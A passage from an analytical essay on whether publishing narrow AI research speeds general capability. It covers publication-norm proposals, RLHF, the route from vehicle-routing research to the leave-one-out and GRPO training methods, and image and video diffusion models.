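The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations, tried to turn these arguments into common practice. Its project on publication norms produced a white paper with six recommendations for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The project also described ways to delay or restrict publication. A team can wait until it has a defence ready, announce a release date in advance, wait until a rival is about to publish, or give the work only to people who ask for it and seem trustworthy.

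The Partnership acknowledged that there is no obvious organisation to warn about a method for making fake videos, whereas someone who finds a flaw in Windows knows to tell Microsoft. It also acknowledged that companies might use safety as an excuse for protecting trade secrets. It suggested that reviewers inside companies identify low-risk work quickly so that researchers could publish it without delay. Google already said that it checked research for possible abuse before sharing it.

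NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, went further in 2020 and required authors to discuss the good and bad effects of their work on society. The Partnership doubted that researchers were the right people to judge this. Few have training in risk assessment, and the indirect effects of research are hard for anyone to anticipate. The GPT-3 paper, which appeared at that year's conference, has a careful statement that covers misuse, bias and energy use at some length, but doesn't address whether publishing a recipe for general capability would speed up a race to build stronger systems. Its authors took the requirement seriously, so more diligence would not have corrected the omission.

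These efforts produced no settled rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

### Testing the safeguards on the transformer paper

None of the safeguards was in place when Google published the transformer, but it is fairly easy to work out what they would have done. A staged release would have started with a small translator, and nobody would have found much misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison depends on there being an attacker, and obvious candidates, such as spammers who write in several languages, would have gained little from slightly better German. A company review would probably have rated the paper low-risk. An impact statement could have covered cheaper translation and translators' jobs, which would have been accurate but incomplete.

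An appendix by Shevlane and Dafoe comes closer to the problem. They advise researchers to judge a line of work by the methods it is likely to lead to, because a harmless paper can lead to harm once others improve the method or apply it to something new. Research on generating images, for example, later helped people put celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. But they were still looking for future misuse, and their framework explicitly leaves out wider dangers from the spread of technology, such as military instability. A reviewer of the transformer paper would have had to foresee a general system several steps away and then decide whether having it sooner was bad.

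Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested reviewing projects at the start, as hospitals do with experiments on people. They recognised that this would be difficult because much AI research develops very general capabilities that others can use for many purposes. Of all these approaches, only MIRI's secrecy would have held back the paper, along with the rest of Google's translation research. It is understandable that the others didn't cover such work, since most aimed to prevent deliberate misuse, and reviewers can at least describe what a misuser might do.

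### Safety research that improves the product

Safety researchers had the same problem with their own work. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way to train a model on people's judgements when nobody can write down exactly what a good answer is. For a language model, it usually works like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person chooses the better one.
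2. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score r. It learns scores that make the recorded choices likely, where the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).
3. The language model writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

If the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 0.5, it predicts that a person will choose A about 82% of the time. The developers then no longer need a person to judge every answer.

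Paul Christiano and other safety researchers worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI systems follow people's intentions. The method also made the systems much better products. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT that November.

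*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* argues that overlap between safety and capabilities research is hard to avoid here, because an AI system that ignores its users' wishes is not worth much to them. It also argues that this kind of overlap is less worrying than some others, since most companies wanted RLHF for the purpose its inventors intended. But if safety research makes large models more profitable, companies will build larger ones sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to control them.

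The essay is more concerned about research on general problems that safety researchers want to solve along the way. For example, a method that keeps a system reliable when it meets unusual inputs could help make advanced AI safe, but it could also help a company build a more capable system without any of the other safety measures. The essay is right that a few safety papers can matter even when thousands of other people are improving AI, because a small contribution to a large field can be a big contribution to the part of it that matters. It counts only about 50 papers on this kind of reliability at a major conference in 2022, and guesses that perhaps ten researchers or groups were working on the version most relevant to very advanced AI, though the second number is little more than a hunch.

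Even so, the essay differs from MIRI on secrecy. It predicts that unpublished discoveries will quickly lose their value as others catch up, and recommends that researchers not do the work if they think the result would be dangerous in other people's hands. That requires them to judge a project before seeing its results, which MIRI had considered too difficult to rely on.

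## 2015–2026: delivery routing supplies a training method for language models

Two pieces of logistics research suggest that a project's usefulness, which attracts money and attention, is a poor predictor of how much it will advance AI in general. The first, a planner that the US military used during the 1991 Gulf War, became famous for the money it saved but did little for the wider field. The second was a neural network that proposed routes with 20 stops. Existing software already did this perfectly, but other researchers later used the network's training method on language models.

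### DART, the planner that paid for itself

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped planners schedule the movement of people, vehicles and supplies. DARPA funded it, as it had the speech recognition contests, and BBN, whose statistical recogniser had won the first contest, led the development. The work was rushed in the autumn of 1990, and military planners used DART that winter.

The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* (1994) states that DART "reportedly" more than offset everything DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites that assessment but drops the "reportedly" and extends the claim to all US government spending on AI. Waltz, in *Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the claim to DARPA, and Hedberg (2002) attributes it to Victor Reis, the agency's director. So the claim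 seems to have come from the agency that paid for the research, and none of the four sources gives an amount or a calculation. DART probably did save a lot of money, but these sources don't establish that it saved more than 30 years of AI funding.

Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, who built DART, wrote in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (1992) that its planning functions "are not new capabilities". The older systems were so awkward that preparing a plan often took longer than the crisis it was for. DART moved the work to modern workstations with a proper database and graphical displays, which cut the time between testing a plan and changing it from days to minutes. Businesses and universities already had this equipment, so the project mostly borrowed technology rather than supplying it to others.

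DART did have some influence, as Berliner and colleagues report that another military project built on its architecture. It was also the first demonstration from a $66 million research programme on planning. In the introduction to the programme's proceedings, Tate wrote that many of its results were having a fundamental effect on research elsewhere. Some enthusiasm is to be expected there, but the contrast with later routing research applies to DART itself, not to everything DARPA funded alongside it.

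### Why train a network to plan routes?

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route for a driver who has to visit a list of addresses and return to the depot. With 20 places, including the depot, there are 19!/2, or about 61 quadrillion, possible routes, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost two years. Computer scientists class the problem as NP-hard, which means they don't expect any method to solve every large case quickly.

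Specialised programs nevertheless do very well on ordinary maps. One, Concorde, found the best trips for 10,000 maps of 100 places in three minutes. But in real deliveries, trucks fill up, some customers are optional, and the value of a visit may be unknown until the driver arrives. Each variation has traditionally needed its own rules of thumb, which take experts a long time to develop, and many variations still have no good ones.

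A network could learn such rules instead. In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and colleagues trained one to copy solved examples, but this requires a program that can already solve the problem. A year later Irwan Bello and colleagues used reinforcement learning. Their network proposed routes, a computer measured their lengths, and training made the shorter ones more likely. This method needed no solved examples, because a route's length is easy to measure even when nobody knows the best route.

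Kool, van Hoof and Welling improved both the network and its training in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (2018). Wouter Kool worked at the University of Amsterdam and at ORTEC, an optimisation company that funded the research. The group adapted Google's transformer, then a year old, so that its attention layers compared addresses instead of words. They left out the transformer's position markers because the order of the listed addresses carries no information. The decoder chooses one stop at a time and excludes visited stops by setting their scores to minus infinity, much as the transformer hides later words. On a poster the following year, Kool and colleagues said the idea was to "translate" a problem into its solution.

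The table shows how much longer each method's trips were than the best possible ones, in per cent.

| Method | 20 places | 50 places | 100 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to the nearest unvisited place | 17.2 | 22.9 | 24.7 |
| Bello's network, one trip | 1.4 | 4.5 | 6.9 |
| Kool's network, one trip | 0.3 | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Kool's network, best of 1,280 trips | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Concorde | 0 | 0 | 0 |

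Concorde was the better choice for anyone who needed only the shortest round trip. Kool and colleagues said they wanted one method for many problems rather than a way to beat Concorde. With the same settings, their network also learned to plan routes for trucks of limited capacity. For 100 customers, its best sampled plans were 3.7% longer than those of the leading specialised program, while plans from Google's general routing software were 9.7% longer.

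### The leave-one-out estimator

Learning from trial and reward requires a way to turn a route's length into an adjustment of the network. Kool's group used REINFORCE, a method from 1992. The network gives each route π a probability p(π), and training tries to reduce the expected length, which is the sum of p(π) L(π) over all routes. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the expected length is

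∇ Σ p(π) L(π) = Σ p(π) L(π) ∇log p(π)

The right-hand side is an average over the routes the network would generate, so a computer can estimate it from a few sampled routes instead of going through all 61 quadrillion.

The trouble is that such estimates are noisy. Every length is positive, so each update would make every sampled route less likely, the good ones only somewhat less than the bad ones. This comes out right over a huge number of samples, but any single update depends heavily on which routes the network happened to propose. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b and use L(π) − b. The baseline leaves the average unchanged as long as it does not depend on the route under judgement, because the probabilities always add up to 1:

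Σ p(π) b ∇log p(π) = b ∇ Σ p(π) = b ∇1 = 0

A good baseline reflects how hard the map is, since a 12-kilometre trip may be excellent on one map and poor on another. Many researchers train a second network, called a critic, to predict this difficulty. In 2018 Kool and colleagues instead ran the best version of their network once more on each map and used the length of that trip as the baseline. This worked better than a critic but took extra computation.

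A year later they found something simpler. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, drew several routes for the same map and judged each one against the average of the others. With k routes, the advantage of route i is

Aᵢ = (sum of the other k − 1 lengths) / (k − 1) − Lᵢ

Suppose the network proposes four routes with lengths of 10, 12, 11 and 15.

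| Length | Average of the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.67 | +2.67 |
| 12 | 12.00 | 0 |
| 11 | 12.33 | +1.33 |
| 15 | 11.00 | −4.00 |

Training raises the probability of the routes with lengths 10 and 11 and lowers that of the longest. The route of length 12 has no effect because its length equals the average of the others. Leaving each route out of its own baseline keeps the estimate correct on average and gives the method its name, the leave-one-out estimator.

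The baseline adds almost no computation because the samples have to be drawn anyway, and the encoder processes the map only once for all of them. Kool and colleagues reported that the network learned from significantly less data. They tested the method on maps of 20 places, for which Concorde already found perfect answers, so the experiment had almost no commercial value. But the formula isn't specific to maps and works for any system that can make several attempts at a task and receive a score for each.

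### From routes to human preferences

Language models trained on human feedback are such systems, because a reward model scores their answers. By 2024 the standard way to train them on those scores was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO uses a critic to predict the reward while the model is writing its answer, and it limits, or "clips", how much each update can change the model. It can require four large networks in memory at once: the model being trained, a copy of the original for comparison, the reward model and the critic.

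In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, argued that much of this machinery was unnecessary. Researchers had designed PPO for networks trained from scratch, where a bad update can wreck the training. A pretrained language model already writes sensible answers, and in their experiments clipping took effect less than 5% of the time. Because the reward arrives only when the answer is complete, they treated the whole answer as a single action, as Kool's group had scored whole routes. They took the leave-one-out estimator from the 2019 routing paper, which they cite, and replaced route lengths with rewards.

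They then compared methods on models of about seven billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that GPT-4 judged better than a reference answer.

| Training method | Summaries (Pythia model) | Conversation (Pythia model) | Conversation (Llama model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE, with average past reward as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
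| Leave-one-out, two answers | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| Leave-one-out, four answers | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

With four answers, the leave-one-out method beat PPO by 10 to 32 percentage points. A much older baseline, shown in the second row, also beat PPO, and it accounts for 60% and 73% of the gain on the two conversation tests and 30% on summaries. Much of the improvement therefore came from dropping PPO's complications, while the idea from routing added six to nine points. The largest gap may also overstate the method's advantage, because the PPO-trained Llama model had settled into answers of about 16 tokens, compared with 61 for leave-one-out. A better-tuned PPO might have scored higher.

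### GRPO and reasoning models

Earlier in the same month, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had published a very similar method. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes a language model for mathematics and introduces group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). DeepSeek also wanted to get rid of the critic, which is typically about as large as the model in training. It is also hard to train, because the reward usually comes only at the last token. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each reward r with the rest of the group:

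Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

The rest of the method stays close to PPO, including the clipping.

Suppose a model answers a mathematics question four times and a checker scores the answers 1, 0, 0 and 1. Under leave-one-out, the other three answers average 1/3 for each correct answer and 2/3 for each wrong one, so the advantages are +0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and +0.67. Under GRPO the mean is 0.5. If the standard deviation is also 0.5, the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Statisticians sometimes divide by three instead of four when they calculate the standard deviation, which would give 0.87 instead of 1. *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which version it uses.)

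The two methods are even closer than they look, because including an answer in its own baseline only multiplies its advantage by (k − 1)/k. With the four routes, the overall mean is 12, and the differences from it are 2, 0, 1 and −3, each three quarters of the leave-one-out figure. GRPO differs mainly in dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. If only one of 64 answers is right, leave-one-out gives it an advantage of 1 and GRPO gives it about 7.9, so rare successes on hard questions count for much more under GRPO. If all the answers receive the same score, the model learns nothing from the question under either method.

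DeepSeek sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions. GRPO raised its seven-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on a set of school-level problems and from 46.8% to 51.7% on competition problems. The model also improved on two Chinese tests, although this stage of training used only English questions.

GRPO became widespread after DeepSeek used it for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and a program can often check the final answer. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and to R1's success. *AgentMath* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model that solves mathematics problems with software tools. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues used the leave-one-out version to train reasoning models in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), a project with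 Meta. They compared 32 attempts at each question, and they credit the baseline to Kool's 2019 paper.

Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, tested both methods on a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, with a calculator available. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 35.8% of puzzles on its first try. This rose to 56.6% with leave-one-out and 44.8% with GRPO, whose training became unstable after about 30 steps. Xu and Wang attribute the instability to GRPO's division by small standard deviations and to the many groups whose answers were all right or all wrong. DAPO, a later variant that keeps the division but discards those uniform groups, reached 66.0%. The comparison used one small puzzle, and the GRPO run was much shorter than the others, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

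Their results also suggest a limit to what such training adds. Given 16 tries at each puzzle, the original model solved 73.7% of the puzzles at least once, and the DAPO model solved 76.6%. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the model more reliable at puzzles it could already solve sometimes. That reliability is valuable to users, but it depends on abilities the model gained in pretraining.

### Did routing really supply the method?

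Kool's group published the estimator for routing, and Ahmadian's group took it from them. The estimator's baseline, the mean of the other samples, predates their work. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, credit the idea to Andriy Mnih and Danilo Rezende, who used a similar baseline in *Variational inference for Monte Carlo objectives* (2016), a paper about training networks that generate data. *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) called it the "leave-one-out" baseline.

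GRPO's origins are less clear. The most similar routing method is POMO, from 2020. A round trip can begin at any of its stops, so POMO starts one route from each of several stops. It then uses the mean cost of all these routes as the baseline, according to *Attention, Filling in The Gaps for Generalization in Routing Problems* (Bdeir, Falkner and Schmidt-Thieme, 2022). GRPO makes the same comparison but adds the division. The section of *DeepSeekMath* that introduces GRPO does not cite POMO, Kool's group, or Mnih and Rezende. It presents GRPO as a simplification of PPO, and the resemblance to POMO is not evidence that DeepSeek took anything from routing.

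Independent discovery is the more likely explanation. Anyone who trains a network by scoring its attempts gets noisy estimates, and comparing several attempts at the same task is a natural way to reduce the noise. In 2020, Kool's group independently derived an estimator for samples that never repeat, then found that it was a special case of one the statistician Murthy had published in 1957 for estimating population totals.

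As a method spreads, papers also become less likely to credit its original source. Xu and Wang cite Ahmadian's group for the leave-one-out method, so a reader who followed only that reference would think the method came from language model research. Relying on citations can therefore lead a historian to miss a method's origin in narrow research, while relying on resemblance between methods can suggest such an origin where there was none.

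Keeping the 2019 paper secret would have changed very little. Ahmadian's group could have found the baseline in the work of Mnih and Rezende, and DeepSeek published its own version without any visible help from routing research. Routing research contributed a clear, tested example of the method that language model researchers could use. To make a real difference, a restriction would have had to cover comparing sampled attempts in every field that used the practice.

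### Savings that go back into AI

Logistics research can also help general AI by freeing up compute, even when it doesn't supply a method. Google must continually decide which data-centre machine should run each job. If the jobs on a machine use all its memory but only 10 of its 16 processors, the other six sit idle. This is a packing problem and, like routing, has far too many possible solutions to check one by one.

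In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses the company's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. The models generate changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for matching jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google reported that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources.

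AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made that part of the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Like the claim about DART, these figures come from the organisation that did the work, but they are specific enough to show the size of the effect. By the scaling law that OpenAI's researchers measured in 2020, 1% more compute lowers a language model's loss by about 0.05%. The saving is worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but it would take many such improvements to noticeably change what its models can do.

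Publication rules would hardly affect this kind of spillover. Google ran the scheduling formula for more than a year before announcing it, and the recovered machines were just as useful during that time.

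## 2015–2026: image generation moves into vision, simulation and text

Routing research is a small field that gave language models a clear example of a useful training method. Image generation is a far larger and better-funded field. Many of today's image and video generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture. Since 2020, researchers have tried to use these generators as general vision systems and as simulated worlds where AI agents can practice. They have also adapted the diffusion method to writing text.

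### How diffusion works

To train a diffusion model, researchers ruin pictures with random noise and have a network learn to repair them. A picture is a list of numbers, scaled here from −1 (black) to 1 (white). Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, added noise in 1,000 small steps, until almost nothing of the picture was left. A formula gives the noisy picture at any step t directly:

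xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here x₀ is the original picture and ε is the noise, one random number for each number in the picture. The quantity ᾱₜ sets the mixture, and it falls from almost 1 at the first step to about 0.00004 at the last. The network sees xₜ and the step number, and has to guess the noise. Its training loss is

L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ, t)‖²

where θ stands for the network's parameters and ε_θ(xₜ, t) is its guess. The double bars with the 2 mean "square the error for each number and add them up", and E means the average over many pictures, steps and samples of noise.

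For example, if a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 and the noise is −0.4, at a step where ᾱₜ is 0.25, the noisy value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × (−0.4), or about 0.054. If the network predicts noise of −0.3, the squared error is 0.01. Solving the formula for x₀ with that prediction gives a brightness of about 0.63, which is too dark but much closer to 0.8 than the noisy value is.

To make a new picture, a program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a small part of it and adds back a little fresh noise, and the cycle repeats 1,000 times. A single large step would produce a blurred average, because pure noise is compatible with almost any picture. Small steps let the network work out the rough layout first and the details later.

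Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion in 2015, using ideas from thermodynamics. Five years later, Ho and colleagues knew of no demonstration that it could produce high-quality pictures. The loss derived from probability theory gives different steps different weights, and Ho and colleagues got much better pictures by dropping the weights. On a standard set of small photographs, a score for the difference between generated and real pictures fell from 13.51 to 3.17. The simpler loss did slightly worse on a measure closely related to perplexity, at 3.75 bits per number against 3.70, so judging image models as IBM judged language models would have favored the version that made worse pictures. Other researchers widely adopted the simpler loss, according to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024).

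Systems that generate images from written descriptions spread in 2022. *BGDB* (2024) singles out latent diffusion, which works on a compressed version of the image, and Stable Diffusion, which is built on it. Diffusion also moved into other narrow fields. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists protein design, material design and weather forecasting among the method's successes.

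### Video generators on tasks they were not trained for

The boldest claim for image generation is that it will do for vision what next-word prediction did for language. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Google's Veo 3, which makes an eight-second video from a picture and a written instruction. They phrased vision tasks as requests for videos. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for the edges to turn into black outlines while everything else faded away. They tried 62 tasks 12 times each and measured seven others more closely, using 18,384 videos in all.

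| Task | Successful videos out of 12 (%) |
|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 100 |
| Outline the edges in a photograph | 92 |
| Pack only the objects that fit into a backpack | 75 |
| Complete a small Sudoku | 67 |
| Colour each object in a photograph separately | 33 |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to the cheese | 17 |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 8 |

Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid when given ten attempts at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2. Specialised programs were still better at classic tasks such as edge detection, where the best program scored 0.90 and Veo 3 reached 0.77 even when Wiedemer and colleagues counted only the best of ten videos. On puzzles about rotated or reflected objects, Veo 3 did worse than random guessing. Its success at completing one kind of symmetrical pattern ranged from 4% to 68% depending on how they phrased the request. It also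 produced videos showing a golf ball going into a vase whose neck was too narrow for it, and false solutions to a set of equations.

Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that Google's service passes each request through a language model that rewrites it before the video generator starts, and they think the Sudoku solutions probably came from that language model. They found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture, but they checked only a few of the tasks this way.

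In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) later separated the two components in other generators. They made cards with a printed question and an empty answer box, and gave the same general instruction with every card. Then they had a language model rewrite the instruction, and finally they deleted only the answer from the rewritten version. The table gives the percentage of cards answered correctly.

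| Generator | Card and general instruction | Rewritten instruction | Rewritten, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4 | 98.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (images) | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| FLUX.3-klein (images) | 0.0 | 83.4 | 0.0 |

The language model had solved the problems, and the generator then drew the solutions it produced. The evidence for this is strong for sums, facts and wordplay, which made up most of the test, but weaker for mazes, where the answer is a path that is awkward to put into words.

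The best follow-up on visual tasks of that kind is *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026), whose 27 tasks include driving a toy car through a maze and folding flat tiles into a solid. A video's score is its progress through the task multiplied by how well it keeps to the rules, so a video in which the car reaches the goal through a wall scores low. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The scores are low partly because He and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed and another had solved in a trial. But spelling out the whole solution in the instruction brought only limited gains, since the generators often could not carry it out.

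Researchers disagree about whether video models do anything like reasoning as they remove noise. In *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) decoded half-finished videos and saw several routes through a maze appear faintly, then fade until one remained. They found such competing candidates in 72% of 200 examples and also described models correcting their own mistakes. He and colleagues counted corrections in four open models and found that wrong solutions became right in under 1% of cases at every stage. At some stages, almost a quarter of the videos switched from one wrong solution to another. Wang and colleagues took most of their illustrations from a model tuned on reasoning puzzles, which may explain part of the difference, but the counts are better evidence of how often correction happens than selected examples are.

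That tuning also shows how unevenly such skills transfer to other tasks. The developers trained the model on a million artificial puzzles. He et al. found that the tuned model beat the untuned one by 40.5 points on tasks that resembled the puzzles, but by only 6.2 points on tasks that did not. This fits the "contingent" view of general capability, which holds that developers have to build each skill separately.

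### Does learning to draw improve understanding?

A network that can draw a convincing street must contain some information about streets. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (Gabeur, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to extract such information. The researchers lightly tuned Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro to answer questions about photographs by producing coloured images. When asked to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, the model produces a picture from which a simple program can read the skateboard's outline. To show distance, it uses colours that each stand for a number of metres.

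The tuned model, Vision Banana, outscored the specialist model SAM 3 at labelling street scenes, 69.9 to 65.2, though a system trained on photographs from the same collection as the test images scored 84.2. It also estimated distances slightly better than the specialist model Depth Anything 3, without any real distance measurements in its tuning data. People liked the ordinary pictures it generated about as much as those it made before tuning.

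This is the best evidence that image generation can contribute to a broader capability, but it has gaps. Two of the tests relied on a Gemini language model to interpret the question or decide whether the object was present. The system also costs much more to run than the small specialists. Most importantly, Nano Banana Pro belongs to the Gemini family, and the experiment has no comparison model that received the same training without learning to generate images, so it can't show how much of the ability came from image generation.

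Comparisons closer to that design have been discouraging. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) covers more than 30 models and compares "unified" ones, which both interpret and generate pictures, with the models they were built from. The unified models generally did worse on standard tests of understanding, despite some improvements. Adding generation may use up capacity, or the extra training may disrupt what the model had already learned.

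A model can also have both abilities with little connection between them. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports a strong case in ChatGPT-5, which could reproduce well-known pictures that it could not accurately describe from memory. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites controlled work in which transfer between drawing and answering questions was stronger in one direction than the other and varied by concept. The same work found, however, that earlier training in generation could speed up later learning from labelled examples.

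Models often score higher when they write out their reasoning before drawing, but *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) points out that merely rewriting the instruction raises the same scores, so some apparent successes have a simpler cause. The paper also cites tests in which systems that keep reasoning and drawing separate beat combined ones. The published comparisons give companies little support for teaching a model to draw in order to improve its reasoning.

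### Generated worlds as training grounds

Video generators might still help by giving AI agents somewhere to practise. A world model of this kind produces video that responds to controls, so pressing a key moves the viewer down a street that the model generates along the way. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, a 2026 position paper, argues for this mainly on the basis of cost. Learning from real attempts is slow and expensive for robots and other agents, but a world model could be trained on those attempts once, and agents could then practise in it at lower cost.

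Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known examples. Google DeepMind (2024) used Genie 2 to create unfamiliar scenes for SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in three-dimensional games. Genie 3 followed in August 2025. It runs at 24 frames a second and keeps a world consistent for minutes, according to *Genie 3*, NeurIPS's summary of a conference talk. Users can change the weather or add objects by typing. Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether Genie 3's worlds would suit future training by generating some for SIMA.

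In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a later agent, SIMA 2, could orient itself and follow instructions in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. SIMA 2 had learned first from human demonstrations and then from its own attempts, with feedback from Gemini. InfoQ (2025) adds that it improved without further demonstrations at tasks it had previously failed, and describes the Genie 3 trials as qualitative.

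In those trials, skills carried over from ordinary games into generated worlds. For generated worlds to be useful for training, skills learned in them must also carry over to other settings. A convincing experiment would give two agents the same amount of practice, one of them in generated worlds, and compare them on a real robot or in an unfamiliar program. Until someone publishes a clear gain from such a test, the case for generated worlds rests mainly on their promise. Errors in the simulation are a danger, since a robot that practises in a world where golf balls slip through narrow necks will learn something false.

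Robot companies are nevertheless building such simulators. The Robot Report's *AGIBOT unveils Genie Envisioner 2.0 to advance world models into scalable simulators* (2026) covers AGIBOT's simulator, which is separate from Google's Genie. The company presents it as a place to train and test robots with less real-world trial and error, but this stated purpose doesn't show how much the robots learn there.

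### Diffusion for text

Image generation's clearest contribution to language models is the diffusion method. Researchers had to change it for text because noise can't produce something halfway between "river" and "bank". They usually replace words with blanks instead. In training, the network fills in blanks at random places in a text. To write, it starts with only blanks and fills them in over several rounds, many at a time.

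Diffusion is attractive for generating text because of its speed. An ordinary language model needs 1,000 passes through the network to write 1,000 tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it. A diffusion model that takes 50 rounds needs only 50 passes. Each pass takes more arithmetic because it covers the whole text, but graphics chips are good at doing such work in parallel. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions another weakness of ordinary models, that they cannot easily change a word once they have written it.

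Words chosen at the same time may not fit together. If a model fills both blanks in "She flew to ___ ___" at once, it may combine "New York" and "Los Angeles" into "New Angeles". Using more rounds reduces such clashes but slows generation. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) scores how closely generated text resembles human writing. A diffusion model that can blank out and redo its earlier choices scored 0.40 with 1,024 rounds and 0.66 with 4,096, while an ordinary model scored 0.76. For a text of 1,000 tokens, 4,096 rounds would mean about four times as many passes as the ordinary model needs.

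*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a small controlled comparison, trained both kinds of model on the same data and hardware. The diffusion model took only 4.7% longer to train. Its texts were less fluent but far more varied: 93.4% of 1,000 samples opened differently, against 3.3% for the ordinary autoregressive model. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (February 2026) found that ordinary models still produced the best samples, though diffusion had closed much of the gap in perplexity at small sizes.

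By October the commercial case was stronger. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* reports that one diffusion model generates roughly 1,200 tokens per second, several times faster than ordinary models with similar scores on agent benchmarks. Production diffusion models often write text in blocks from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. Faster generation could also make training cheaper, since methods such as GRPO have a model write dozens of answers to every question.

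### Has image generation given much back?

A sceptic could say that image generation has mostly borrowed from language research and returned little. As early as 2020, Ho's network used self-attention and adapted the transformer's method of marking word positions to mark how noisy a picture was. Gabeur and colleagues copied instruction tuning from language models. *ViDecide* (2026) reports that video models solve multi-step puzzles better when they generate frames in order, each building on the last, much as a language model generates text. Two video models tuned for reasoning had solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of one set of such puzzles.

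I would expect the sceptic to be right about reasoning in particular.

The internet has many written arguments and worked solutions but few pictures that show how somebody solved a problem, so a model trained on text has far more reasoning to imitate than one trained on images. Sceptics who doubt that image generation research feeds general capability have a weaker case on vision, because Vision Banana replaced several specialist models with one system. The research has also contributed to text generation through diffusion, although *Diffusion Language Models* still describes word-by-word generation as the dominant approach.

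The second half of Chu's study suggests that the balance could change. Chu and colleagues trained new models from scratch that took in and produced only pictures, with every question and answer drawn as pixels. These models learned to reason. The error per step fell from 0.174 to 0.037 as the models grew from 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, and a power law fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest one's error to within 2%. On one task that mixed sums with painting, drawing the intermediate steps raised accuracy from 29.2% to 98.1%. On word problems, GRPO raised accuracy from 23.7% to 84.6%. The models are tiny and the puzzles simple, but the results indicate that current generators fail at such questions because of how developers train them, not because they work with pixels. The study also borrows further from work on language, including scaling laws, written-out steps and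 GRPO.

Diffusion is a useful counterexample to the transformer for decisions about publishing. A reviewer of Ho's paper in 2020 would probably have worried, reasonably, about fake photographs. Holding the paper back over concerns about general AI would have delayed work on proteins and weather forecasts to slow a contribution to general AI that was still modest six years later.

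## 2021–2026: code completion becomes a means of building AI

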